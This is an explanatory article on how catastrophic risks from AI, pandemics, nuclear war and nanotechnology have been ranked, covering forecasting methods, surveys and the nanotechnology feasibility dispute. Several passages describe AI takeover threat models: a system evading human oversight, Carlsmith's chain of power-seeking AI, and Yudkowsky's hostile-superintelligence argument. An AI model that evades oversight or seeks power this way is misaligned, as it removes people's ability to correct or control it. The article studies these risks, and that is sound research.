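# Ranking catastrophic risks against each other: methods, results and track record, 2005 to 2026

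## What it means to rank catastrophic risks

A global catastrophic risk is an event that could kill a large share of humanity or end it altogether. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, charitable funders, governments and professional forecasters have tried to rank these risks, mostly to decide where money and researchers should go first. Artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology have each ranked at or near the top of at least one list. The lists often differ, partly because the people who made them disagree about the risks themselves, and partly because they counted different outcomes, over different periods, using different methods.

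### The four risks

Nuclear war has been studied the longest of the four risks. The world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). In the worst scenarios, most deaths come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere, dims sunlight for years and ruins harvests. One modelling team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people. Another expects far less soot and a milder outcome.

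Pandemics can start in nature or in a laboratory. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. An engineered pathogen, released by accident or on purpose, might be worse than anything in nature. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an early philosophical survey of the field, gives the example of Australian researchers who altered the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. The altered virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

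The AI scenario that leads most directly to extinction is loss of control, in which a system more capable than people pursues goals its makers did not intend and evades human oversight because oversight would obstruct those goals. Analysts also worry about AI as a weapon of war and AI that speeds up dangerous research in other fields, especially biology.

Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a hypothetical technology in which machines build products atom by atom. Bostrom mainly feared that someone would deliberately release bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. He was less worried about this happening by accident, a scenario known as "gray goo", because engineers could design against it.

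### What counts, and by when

Extinction is the death of all humans, but "global catastrophe" has no agreed definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal with a threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another with a threshold of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second. The 2022 forecasting tournament and the expert panels after it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament also counted a fall below 5,000 survivors as extinction.

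An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom introduced the idea for outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves rejects the simpler proposal that the term should mean only human extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out some day.

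Changing the severity threshold can reverse a ranking, and so can changing the horizon, the date by which the event must happen. The 2022 tournament shows both effects. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report estimates from its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Their median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. For extinction by 2100, it was 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI. They therefore rated nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction estimates by the catastrophe estimates roughly explains the reversal, because it implies that about one in six AI catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with fewer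 than one in fifty nuclear catastrophes.

The ranking of extinction risks also depends on the date. The same forecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 from nuclear war at ten times the risk from AI, but for extinction by 2050 they put the risk from AI at three times the risk from nuclear war. An existing arsenal is dangerous every year, whereas the danger from a technology still in development depends on when it arrives.

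For the same reason, converting estimates to a common period helps only up to a point. Aird (2020) compiled a database of published estimates and converted figures for total extinction risk to risk per century. The philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries looks worse than the 19% by 2100 from a 2008 Oxford conference, but per century Leslie's figure comes to about 7% and the conference's to about 20%. The conversion is valid only if the risk is the same every year, an assumption that may be tolerable for asteroids but is almost certainly wrong for AI.

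### Three different orders

With the threshold and the horizon fixed, a person can still rank risks by probability, by expected harm (probability multiplied by severity), or by how much good an extra dollar or worker would do. Each of the three invented hazards below ranks first on a different one of these measures.

| Invented hazard | Chance this century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that an extra $100 million removes | Expected lives saved |
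|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 million | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 |
| B | 2% | 4 billion | 80 million | 0.05% | 40,000 |
| C | 1% | 2 billion | 20 million | 2% | 400,000 |

The hazards rank A, B, C by probability; B, C, A by expected deaths; and C, A, B by lives saved per extra $100 million. Hazard B comes last on the third measure because, in this example, governments already spend heavily on it and the cheap precautions are in place, while hardly anyone works on C.

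The severity column includes only people who would die, which is a moral choice. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent needs a far larger number for any hazard that could kill everyone, and then even a small chance of extinction can outweigh everything else in the table. If extinction is the only outcome considered, severity is the same for every hazard, so ranking by probability gives the same order as ranking by expected harm, though ranking by the value of extra effort can still give a different one.

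Real forecasters also rank risks differently depending on the question. The superforecasters who thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe still gave AI the largest share when Hadshar's colleagues asked them to divide an additional $10,000 among the risks. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on the risks, they put nuclear war first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. Twenty years earlier, Bostrom had combined these ways of ranking, calling a risk more serious, other things equal, if it is probable and if human action can change that probability.

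### Where the numbers come from

The oldest way to estimate these risks is from historical frequency. An analyst counts past events of one kind and divides by the years of record to get an annual chance. If the worst case has never happened, the analyst fits a curve to the smaller cases and extends it, as researchers have done with deaths from influenza and from biological attacks. The method needs a record, so it suits natural pandemics best. It is of some use for nuclear war, mainly through near misses, but cannot be applied directly to nanotechnology or a superhuman AI.

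Even a good historical record can give a misleading estimate of risk. If an asteroid strike has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, there is about a two-in-three chance that a century of data will include none. Past events that would have wiped out humanity cannot appear in the record, an effect researchers call the anthropic shadow. Risks also change as conditions do. Air travel, megacities and factory farming may make pandemics more likely than history suggests, while better laboratory safety reduces the risk.

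A second family of methods breaks an unprecedented disaster into steps. In a fault tree, a technique from safety engineering, the analyst puts the disaster at the top and works backwards through its causes. Where several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities; where any one of them is enough, the analyst adds them, with a correction for overlap. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for AI follows the simplest version, a chain, in which each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

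- developers become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a feasible cost: 65%;
- they have strong incentives to do so: 80%;
- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do: 40%;
- some of the systems in use then seek power and cause very large damage, on the order of a trillion dollars: 65%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 14% by 2070. Anyone who disagrees can say which step is wrong. But every input for AI is a judgement, as it would be for nanotechnology. For nuclear war, some inputs can come from history, such as how often superpowers get into crises.

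Teams that follow the same steps can still reach very different answers. Two teams estimated the chance that influenza research would cause a global pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment would then fail. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Expert elicitation means asking informed people for probabilities in a structured way and combining their answers. It needs only experts and clear questions, so it can handle all four risks. Up to 2020, researchers seldom used it for existential risks, and most forecasts of the danger from AI came from plain surveys that simply pooled the answers. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer, read an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. The way questions are asked can greatly affect the answers.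 When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He then asked what properties such a disease would need and what fundamental reason ruled it out. Only one specialist still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health responses would always stop it in time.

In a forecasting tournament, many people compete to answer many questions, and organisers score the answers against what happened and give more weight to those who did well. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A tournament can include any of the four risks, but it needs questions that resolve, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies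 two obstacles, slow feedback on accuracy and the lack of good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes. Superforecasters' advantage also shrinks markedly on questions more than a year ahead. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

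Scoring frameworks, which funders and career advisers favour, are meant to estimate the value of extra effort on a problem. The user rates each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability, then combines the ratings. These frameworks can be applied to any risk that someone is willing to rate, but the importance rating depends on an estimate of probability, which has to come from one of the methods above.

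### The 2020 review and Baum's reply

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give the fullest comparison of these methods in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They sorted the literature into ten methods and rated each for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness to policy. Their review covers only probabilities, so it excludes scoring frameworks.

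| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (fault trees that allow for dependence between causes) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models, e.g. of climate | High | High | Very low | High |
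| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys, averaged | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by skill, including superforecasting | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The review finds no method best overall, and its ratings of the methods are themselves informal judgements. Of the 66 sources it covers, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Sources on asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics used models and historical rates. A list that puts AI above asteroids therefore compares an estimate based on opinion with one based on counted impacts, and some of the gap between them may come from the difference in method.

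Beard and colleagues also criticized researchers for continuing to cite poor estimates when better ones existed. Many researchers, they wrote, left out their uncertainty or their reasoning, mainly because they feared looking less credible. The review recommends wider use of structured elicitation, especially for AI, where unstructured surveys were the norm.

Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, replied with *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. The paper splits the probability of an existential catastrophe into the chance that the initial event happens and the chance that its severity then passes the threshold. If a nuclear war had a 10% chance of happening and a 1% chance of ending civilisation once it happened (invented figures), multiplying them would give a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The two factors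 call for different expertise, and a method that suits one may be useless for the other. Estimating the chance of a nuclear war requires knowledge of deterrence and accidents, while estimating the chance that it would end civilisation requires knowledge of how survivors would grow food.

Baum also found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. And he questioned how often anyone needs the numbers, since many decisions about reducing a risk do not depend on its exact probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepting the trade-off but arguing that the field could easily improve on both ease and rigour, because many existing estimates had been made with little care. That seems right, since stating a range and a reason takes almost no effort. But it does not help with the harder problem that, for AI and nanotechnology, the better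 methods still need inputs that nobody has.

### Medians

The usual summary of many people's estimates is the median, the middle answer when they are sorted. A few extreme answers barely change the median but can greatly change the mean, the ordinary average. Aird recorded that in July 2019 the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 1% and the mean was 8%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers, which readers can't see from the median alone.

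The median forecasts for individual risks also do not generally add up to the median forecast for the total risk. For example, three forecasters might each think that one of three risks stands out, but disagree about which. If only one of the three can end humanity, each forecaster's total is the sum of their figures for the three risks.

| Forecaster | AI | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
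| First | 9% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Second | 1% | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Third | 1% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The separate medians sum to 3%, although all three people put the total at 11%. The sum can also be too high. If each forecaster gave 5% to two of the risks and nothing to a different third one, every median would be 5% and the sum 15%, although everyone would put the total at 10%. Beard and colleagues note a similar problem with multiplication, where the median chance of superintelligence times the median chance that it would cause extinction can differ substantially from the group's own median for extinction by that route.

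In published forecasts, the probabilities for separate hazards can combine to less or more than the forecast for the total. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and hazards that people do not cause add up to about 0.47%, while their median for the total, a separate question, was 1%. Some of that gap may also come from risks that no separate question covered. The difference is in the other direction in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, a calculation from Metaculus community predictions. It gives about 4.3% for extinction this century when it combines the separate hazards as if they were independent, and about 1.8% when it starts from Metaculus forecasts for a catastrophe of any kind.

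## Early lists and the 2008 Oxford survey

In the mid-2000s, a handful of authors ranked the dangers to humanity, relying mostly on their own judgement. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper on existential risk from recent years. The paper was his own, from 2002, and the books were by John Leslie, the British astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner.

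### Bostrom's list

Bostrom divided existential risks into four groups. One of them, which he called "bangs", covers sudden extinction, whether by accident or on purpose. He tried to rank the bangs by how likely each was to cause extinction, though he gave no figures and offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living
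4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered pathogen
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters, such as an accident in a particle accelerator
9. natural disease
10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

Nanotechnology came first because Bostrom thought a destructive self-copying robot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide system for stopping one, which implied a dangerous period before the defence was ready. Regulators would struggle to police the technology, since it needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. If states acquired it, each would have strong reasons to arm quickly and strike first.

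He counted nuclear war as an extinction risk because nobody could be sure that an all-out war wouldn't kill everyone, though he did not claim that it would. The effects on climate were poorly understood, future arsenals might exceed those of the Cold War, and survivors living in stone-age conditions might die out later. Four years later, in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, Bostrom (2006) judged existing stockpiles probably too small to cause extinction even in an all-out war, which is hard to reconcile with ranking nuclear war second.

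In the AI scenario, people make a mistake in designing a superintelligence. For example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. AI may have worried him more than its fourth place suggests, because he also listed flawed superintelligence under "shrieks", scenarios in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a tiny part of what it could have. He thought shrieks had substantial probability too.

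Bostrom imagined a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic engineering a virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. He doubted that anyone could contain the knowledge needed to do this, since the mousepox researchers had published their results openly. He ranked natural hazards low because humanity had already survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, but acknowledged that the anthropic shadow might weaken this argument.

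Bostrom considered it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He gave no time frame for that figure in 2002, but in *The Future of Humanity* he applied it to this century. He also warned of a "good-story bias", in which people overrate scenarios that would make a good film. The warning applies to his own list, because a disaster caused by swarms of tiny robots would suit a film better than one caused by a new strain of influenza.

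### Rees and Posner

Rees gave a bleaker figure, but it concerned the survival of civilisation rather than extinction. *End of the world?*, a review of his 2003 book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him as giving "our present civilization on Earth" no better than even odds of lasting the century. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* blurs this distinction by reporting the figure as the odds that "we" would survive the century.

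Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, explained why newer technologies worried him more than nuclear weapons. In the twentieth century, only the few leaders of the nuclear superpowers could cause destruction on a vast scale. In the twenty-first, engineered airborne viruses might wipe out populations, and ordinary citizens might gain that kind of power, so one person's malice or mistake could be enough. Rees suspected that the world would never reach that extreme. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and society might decay under the strain of knowing that nobody could prevent the next attack.

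The chapters of Rees (2003), *Our final hour*, the American edition, run from "terror and error" through asteroids and environmental damage to extreme risks. Rees worried about how many people could start a disaster, but that concern does not yield a ranking of hazards. The environmentalist Sir Crispin Tickell doubted the even odds in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and professed greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognised the problems.

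Posner was more selective. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe*, describes how he sorted catastrophes into four kinds and examined one of each:

| Kind of catastrophe | Posner's example | Why it concerned him |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Asteroid impact | A ten-kilometre asteroid, which strikes every 50 to 100 million years, would kill most or all people |
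| Scientific accident | Particle accelerator accident | An exotic particle called a strangelet might convert all the matter on Earth; most physicists thought this vanishingly unlikely |
| Side effect of ordinary activity | Climate change | Warming might trigger an abrupt change, such as the loss of major ice sheets |
| Deliberate | Bioterrorism | Genetic engineering might produce a germ deadlier than any in nature |

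On bioterrorism, Posner reasoned that a natural germ is unlikely to become lethal enough to kill everyone, because natural selection does not favour germs that kill all their hosts, but that this limit does not apply to someone designing a weapon. Dozens of countries had suitable laboratories, and about ten had known or suspected bioweapons programmes.

Posner set aside natural pandemics as too small. He also set aside self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent machines, two of the top four items on Bostrom's list, because they would become real threats only after decades of scientific progress. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he took modest comfort from the delay because it left time to prepare for the worst dangers. Bostrom ranked risks by how likely they were to end humanity eventually, while Posner wanted to know where governments should act now.

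Posner mainly used a calculation he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided annual spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause to get the yearly probability that the spending implied. The world spent about $4 million a year on asteroids. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, which at $2 million per life is a loss of $3 quadrillion. The spending therefore made sense only if the yearly chance of such a strike was about 1 in 800 million. The scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000, roughly 3,000 times higher, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

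Parson found the conclusion about asteroids persuasive but the method weak, because it ignores what the money would achieve. The right amount to spend on prevention is zero if nothing can prevent the disaster, however likely it is, and small if a small sum would remove the danger completely. Posner's calculation can reveal a large mismatch between spending and danger, but it can't rank risks by the value of extra effort.

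By 2005, these authors agreed on little except that engineered pathogens were a serious danger. Bostrom ranked nuclear war second and AI fourth. Posner did not include nuclear war among his four risks and considered AI too remote. Bostrom also pointed out that people who consider the threats severe are more likely to write books about them, which would make the published odds too high.

### The 2008 survey

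The first collective ranking came from a conference on global catastrophic risks held in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008 by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that Bostrom directed. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, gave participants an informal questionnaire. It asked for their best guess at the chance that, before 2100, various disasters would kill at least one million people, kill at least one billion, or cause human extinction.

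The survey was simpler than later forecasting studies. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered or what their specialities were, and they described no discussion, revision of answers or weighting by skill. Their five-page report gives the medians below. The last column divides the extinction median by the median for one billion deaths.

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
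|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
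| Overall | not asked | not asked | 19% | |

The ranking depends heavily on the death threshold. For one million deaths, nuclear war and an engineered pandemic were each at 30%, three times the figure for AI. For one billion deaths, nuclear war and an engineered pandemic were each twice as likely as AI. For extinction, AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for first place, at five times the figure for nuclear war and two and a half times the figure for an engineered pandemic. Natural pandemics fell furthest. They ranked second to war in general for one million deaths, at 60%, but were at 0.05% for extinction.

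Some of these comparisons are uneven because Sandberg and Bostrom counted deaths in two ways. For wars and nuclear terrorism, they asked about the total killed across all events, but for pandemics they asked only about the single biggest outbreak. Two nuclear wars that killed 600,000 people each would pass the one-million threshold, but two engineered pandemics of that size would not. The difference matters most in the one-million column, the only one that events since 2008 have begun to test.

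The talks at the conference help explain the nuclear figures. Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, said that a war using most of the American and Russian arsenals would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians, according to *The End of Humanity*, Reason magazine's report from the conference. Those totals are far above one million but well short of one billion, so most of the deaths in a war that killed a billion people would have to occur in other countries or result from later effects such as famine. The speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause human extinction.

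The nanotechnology speakers, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, expected desktop factories that could make almost anything, including weapons far more powerful than today's. Like Bostrom, they thought attack would be easier than defence and rivals would be tempted to strike first. The respondents also agreed with Bostrom that malice was a bigger danger than accident, rating nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. Nanotechnology kept the top place it had held in 2002, but later rankings dropped it for lack of progress.

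### One billion dead, or everyone

AI is the only risk in the survey with the same median estimate for one billion deaths and for extinction. Taken literally, the two figures imply that any AI disaster that killed at least a billion people would kill everyone. The medians for nuclear war imply that nine out of ten disasters on that scale would leave survivors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the conference a reason to expect this pattern. According to Reason magazine, he argued that a hostile superintelligent machine would kill humanity without a final battle. Nobody could hide from it, and people would have only one chance to build a friendly machine. A virus spreads less easily as potential victims become scarce, and a war ends when the weapons run out or someone surrenders. A machine that could kill a billion people while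 they resisted could probably find the rest, and would have no reason to stop if it regarded humans as an obstacle.

The 10% figure for a million deaths fits this explanation less well. It is twice the extinction figure, which suggests that respondents also imagined AI disasters that killed millions of people and then ended. The equal medians may also overstate how many people held the all-or-nothing view, because individual respondents may have answered the two questions differently, and people guessing small probabilities tend to choose round numbers such as 5%. The 2022 superforecasters' medians are far from that view, implying that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction.

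### The 19% total

The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. The eight separate extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, but that sum counts some disasters twice because "all wars" includes nuclear wars and would also include a war that states fought with nanotechnology or engineered germs. Removing nuclear war lowers the sum to 16.6%. Removing "all wars" instead lowers it to 13.6%, which is too low if some wars could cause extinction by other means.

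Either way, the estimate for total risk is higher than the sum of the estimates for individual risks. Some of the gap is probably due to dangers the questionnaire did not cover. Respondents added others, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters, ecological collapse, asteroids, physics experiments and threats that nobody can yet specify. Some of these could kill everyone, while others, such as a totalitarian government, would more likely ruin humanity's prospects without causing extinction. The rest of the gap may come from adding medians.

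### Reasons for caution

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. This could matter a great deal for speculative technologies. Suppose that seven people put the risk from nanotechnology weapons at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%, and four others leave the question blank because they consider such weapons impossible. The median of the seven answers is 5%. Counting the blanks as zeros reduces it to 2%. (These numbers are invented, since the report does not say how many people skipped each question.)

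Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned two biases. Unpacking bias leads people to rate an outcome as more probable after seeing it broken down into specific causes, so a list of eight causes of death may raise estimates of the total. The availability heuristic leads people to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind, which could have affected participants who were attending four days of lectures on catastrophe. Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned ordinary optimism and pessimism, but did not estimate the size or direction of any of these effects.

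Selection bias is another problem. The Future of Humanity Institute invited experts on a range of risks and took registrations through its website. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risks probably consider human extinction more likely than their colleagues who stay at home, much as Bostrom had suspected of people who write books about it. The speakers listed in the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* programme included specialists in comets, influenza, insurance and nuclear terrorism, so many of the answers about AI probably came from people who worked on something else. The programme listed one lecture devoted to AI, by Yudkowsky, and one to molecular manufacturing, by Treder and Phoenix. All three speakers belonged to organisations concerned with the technology they were warning about.

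This selection could have affected the ranking of the risks as well as the overall level of the estimates. A physicist who thought molecular nanotechnology impossible had little reason to attend, but someone sceptical that nuclear weapons would cause extinction might well have come to discuss nuclear terrorism. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people already interested in these risks believed in 2008 than of what experts on each risk believed.

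The respondents' policy recommendations did not simply follow the ranking. Several recommended nuclear disarmament, and there was much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, although nuclear and biotechnology risks both ranked below AI and nanotechnology for extinction. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes so that these technologies would end up in the right hands.

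Many of the participants stayed on for a policy workshop the next day, which Tickell chaired. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) includes a recommendation that government assess catastrophic risks with prediction markets, the Delphi technique and peer review, and watch for institutional agendas and cognitive biases that might skew the results.

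## How nanotechnology left the rankings

Nanotechnology weapons topped Bostrom's list in 2002 and tied with AI for first place in the 2008 survey of extinction risks. Most later tables of odds give nanotechnology a low probability or omit it. Nobody had shown in the meantime that the technology was impossible, and the scientific dispute over it ended without a clear resolution.

### From gray goo to cheap weapons

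The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described both the promise and the dangers of nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines able to bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including copies of themselves. Such machines might outcompete living things, a scenario known as gray goo. Artificial "plants" with solar cells for leaves could crowd out real ones, and tough artificial bacteria could spread on the wind and consume the biosphere. Drexler wrote that replicating assemblers and thinking machines both posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

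Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* described something closer to a factory. Fixed arrays of tiny devices would guide molecules into place, larger devices would join the parts, and the whole "nanofactory" might fit on a desk. Drexler calculated that such equipment could double itself in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). At that rate, a kilogram of machinery would grow to about 400 kilograms in a day, as long as someone kept supplying raw materials.

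A factory like that could also produce weapons. It would run on common elements such as carbon and oxygen, make prototypes on the spot, and let a country or a small group build an arsenal without an industrial base. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), an investigation by the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites new types of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium as especially worrying examples.

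By 2004, Drexler considered strategic competition a more serious danger than runaway machines. That year, he and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. Manufacturers would therefore have no need for a robot that feeds itself and replicates in the wild, and nobody would make one by accident. In a Times Higher Education article, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from strategic competition. Phoenix thought that someone would probably try to make gray goo eventually. But since armies want weapons they can aim, it makes sense that both men expected other dangers to be more likely and to arrive sooner.

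This shift made nanotechnology harder to rank as a separate risk. Gray goo would be a new cause of human extinction. But if a nanofactory makes centrifuges for enriching uranium and a nuclear war follows, an analyst could count the deaths under nuclear war as reasonably as under nanotechnology.

### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. Smalley credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but in 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers could not work. He said that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go.

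The two men argued the point in four letters. The journalist Rudy Baum (2003) introduced them for readers of Chemical & Engineering News in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler called the fingers a straw man. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein builders) do. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so machines like them could never make steel, silicon or anything else that water would spoil. If Drexler had a dry equivalent in mind, Smalley wrote, it relied on chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

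Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain only conveyors, computers and positioning devices, with no enzymes or swarms of robots. He said that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that each device could carry out around a million steps a second. Smalley still disagreed. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but seldom the desired one, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions can be controlled by position alone.

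Smalley and Drexler disagreed mainly about the length of that list, and neither had a working device to settle it. Both also worried about public opinion. Smalley feared that frightening stories would make nanotechnology lose public support, while Drexler warned that a country that neglected the technology would in effect disarm itself. None of the people Open Philanthropy later interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled the question.

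In 2004, a report on nanotechnology by Britain's Royal Society found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry. But only two pages of the report dealt with the subject. They cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. They also seem to discuss free-moving assemblers, which Drexler had already replaced with factories in his proposals.

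At the request of Congress, the United States National Research Council studied molecular self-assembly, in which molecules form structures on their own, as they do in a growing crystal. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), concludes that the process already works for materials and simple devices, but that errors limit its use for anything complex. Suppose, for illustration, that each join between parts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A structure with 100,000 joins would then be perfect about 90% of the time, one with a million joins about 37% of the time, and one with ten million joins only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by rejecting bad parts and correcting mistakes, and a nanofactory would have to do the same.

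To make large objects, a nanofactory would also need to be very fast and waste almost no energy. Drexler had calculated that this was possible. The committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations, but said the speeds, error rates and efficiencies of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments. Researchers had already removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and placed single phosphorus atoms in the gaps, though slowly and with great difficulty. The committee estimated that industry would work at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s, if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years. That would still be a way of patterning chips, which is far short of a desktop factory.

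### Later estimates

Nick Beckstead, who carried out Open Philanthropy's investigation, interviewed Drexler, Phoenix and three other scientists. They generally found it plausible that some form of the technology could work in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, thought it would work only for a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, doubted that anyone could get from soft, biological machines to hard, dry ones. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version that could transform society might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

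Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology received little attention but did not yet pose a significant risk. It was unsure whether speeding up development would do more good than harm, and suspected that policy research would achieve little until scientists agreed on whether the technology could work. The people it interviewed expected anyone watching the field closely to have plenty of warning of dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, likewise treats the low investment in the technology as a reason for less urgency.

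Beckstead disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler, and his investigation relied heavily on Drexler's views. This would probably bias the result in favour of Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology, which makes the finding of no immediate danger more convincing.

In 2022, a researcher who had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject published some rough guesses and warned that they were unstable:

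| Question | Guess |
|---|---|
| Is advanced nanotechnology feasible at all? | 20–70% |
| If it is feasible, when will it arrive? | Median of 2110 |
| Will it arrive by 2040, without transformative AI coming first? | 1–2% |
| Will it arrive by 2040, after transformative AI? | 3% |

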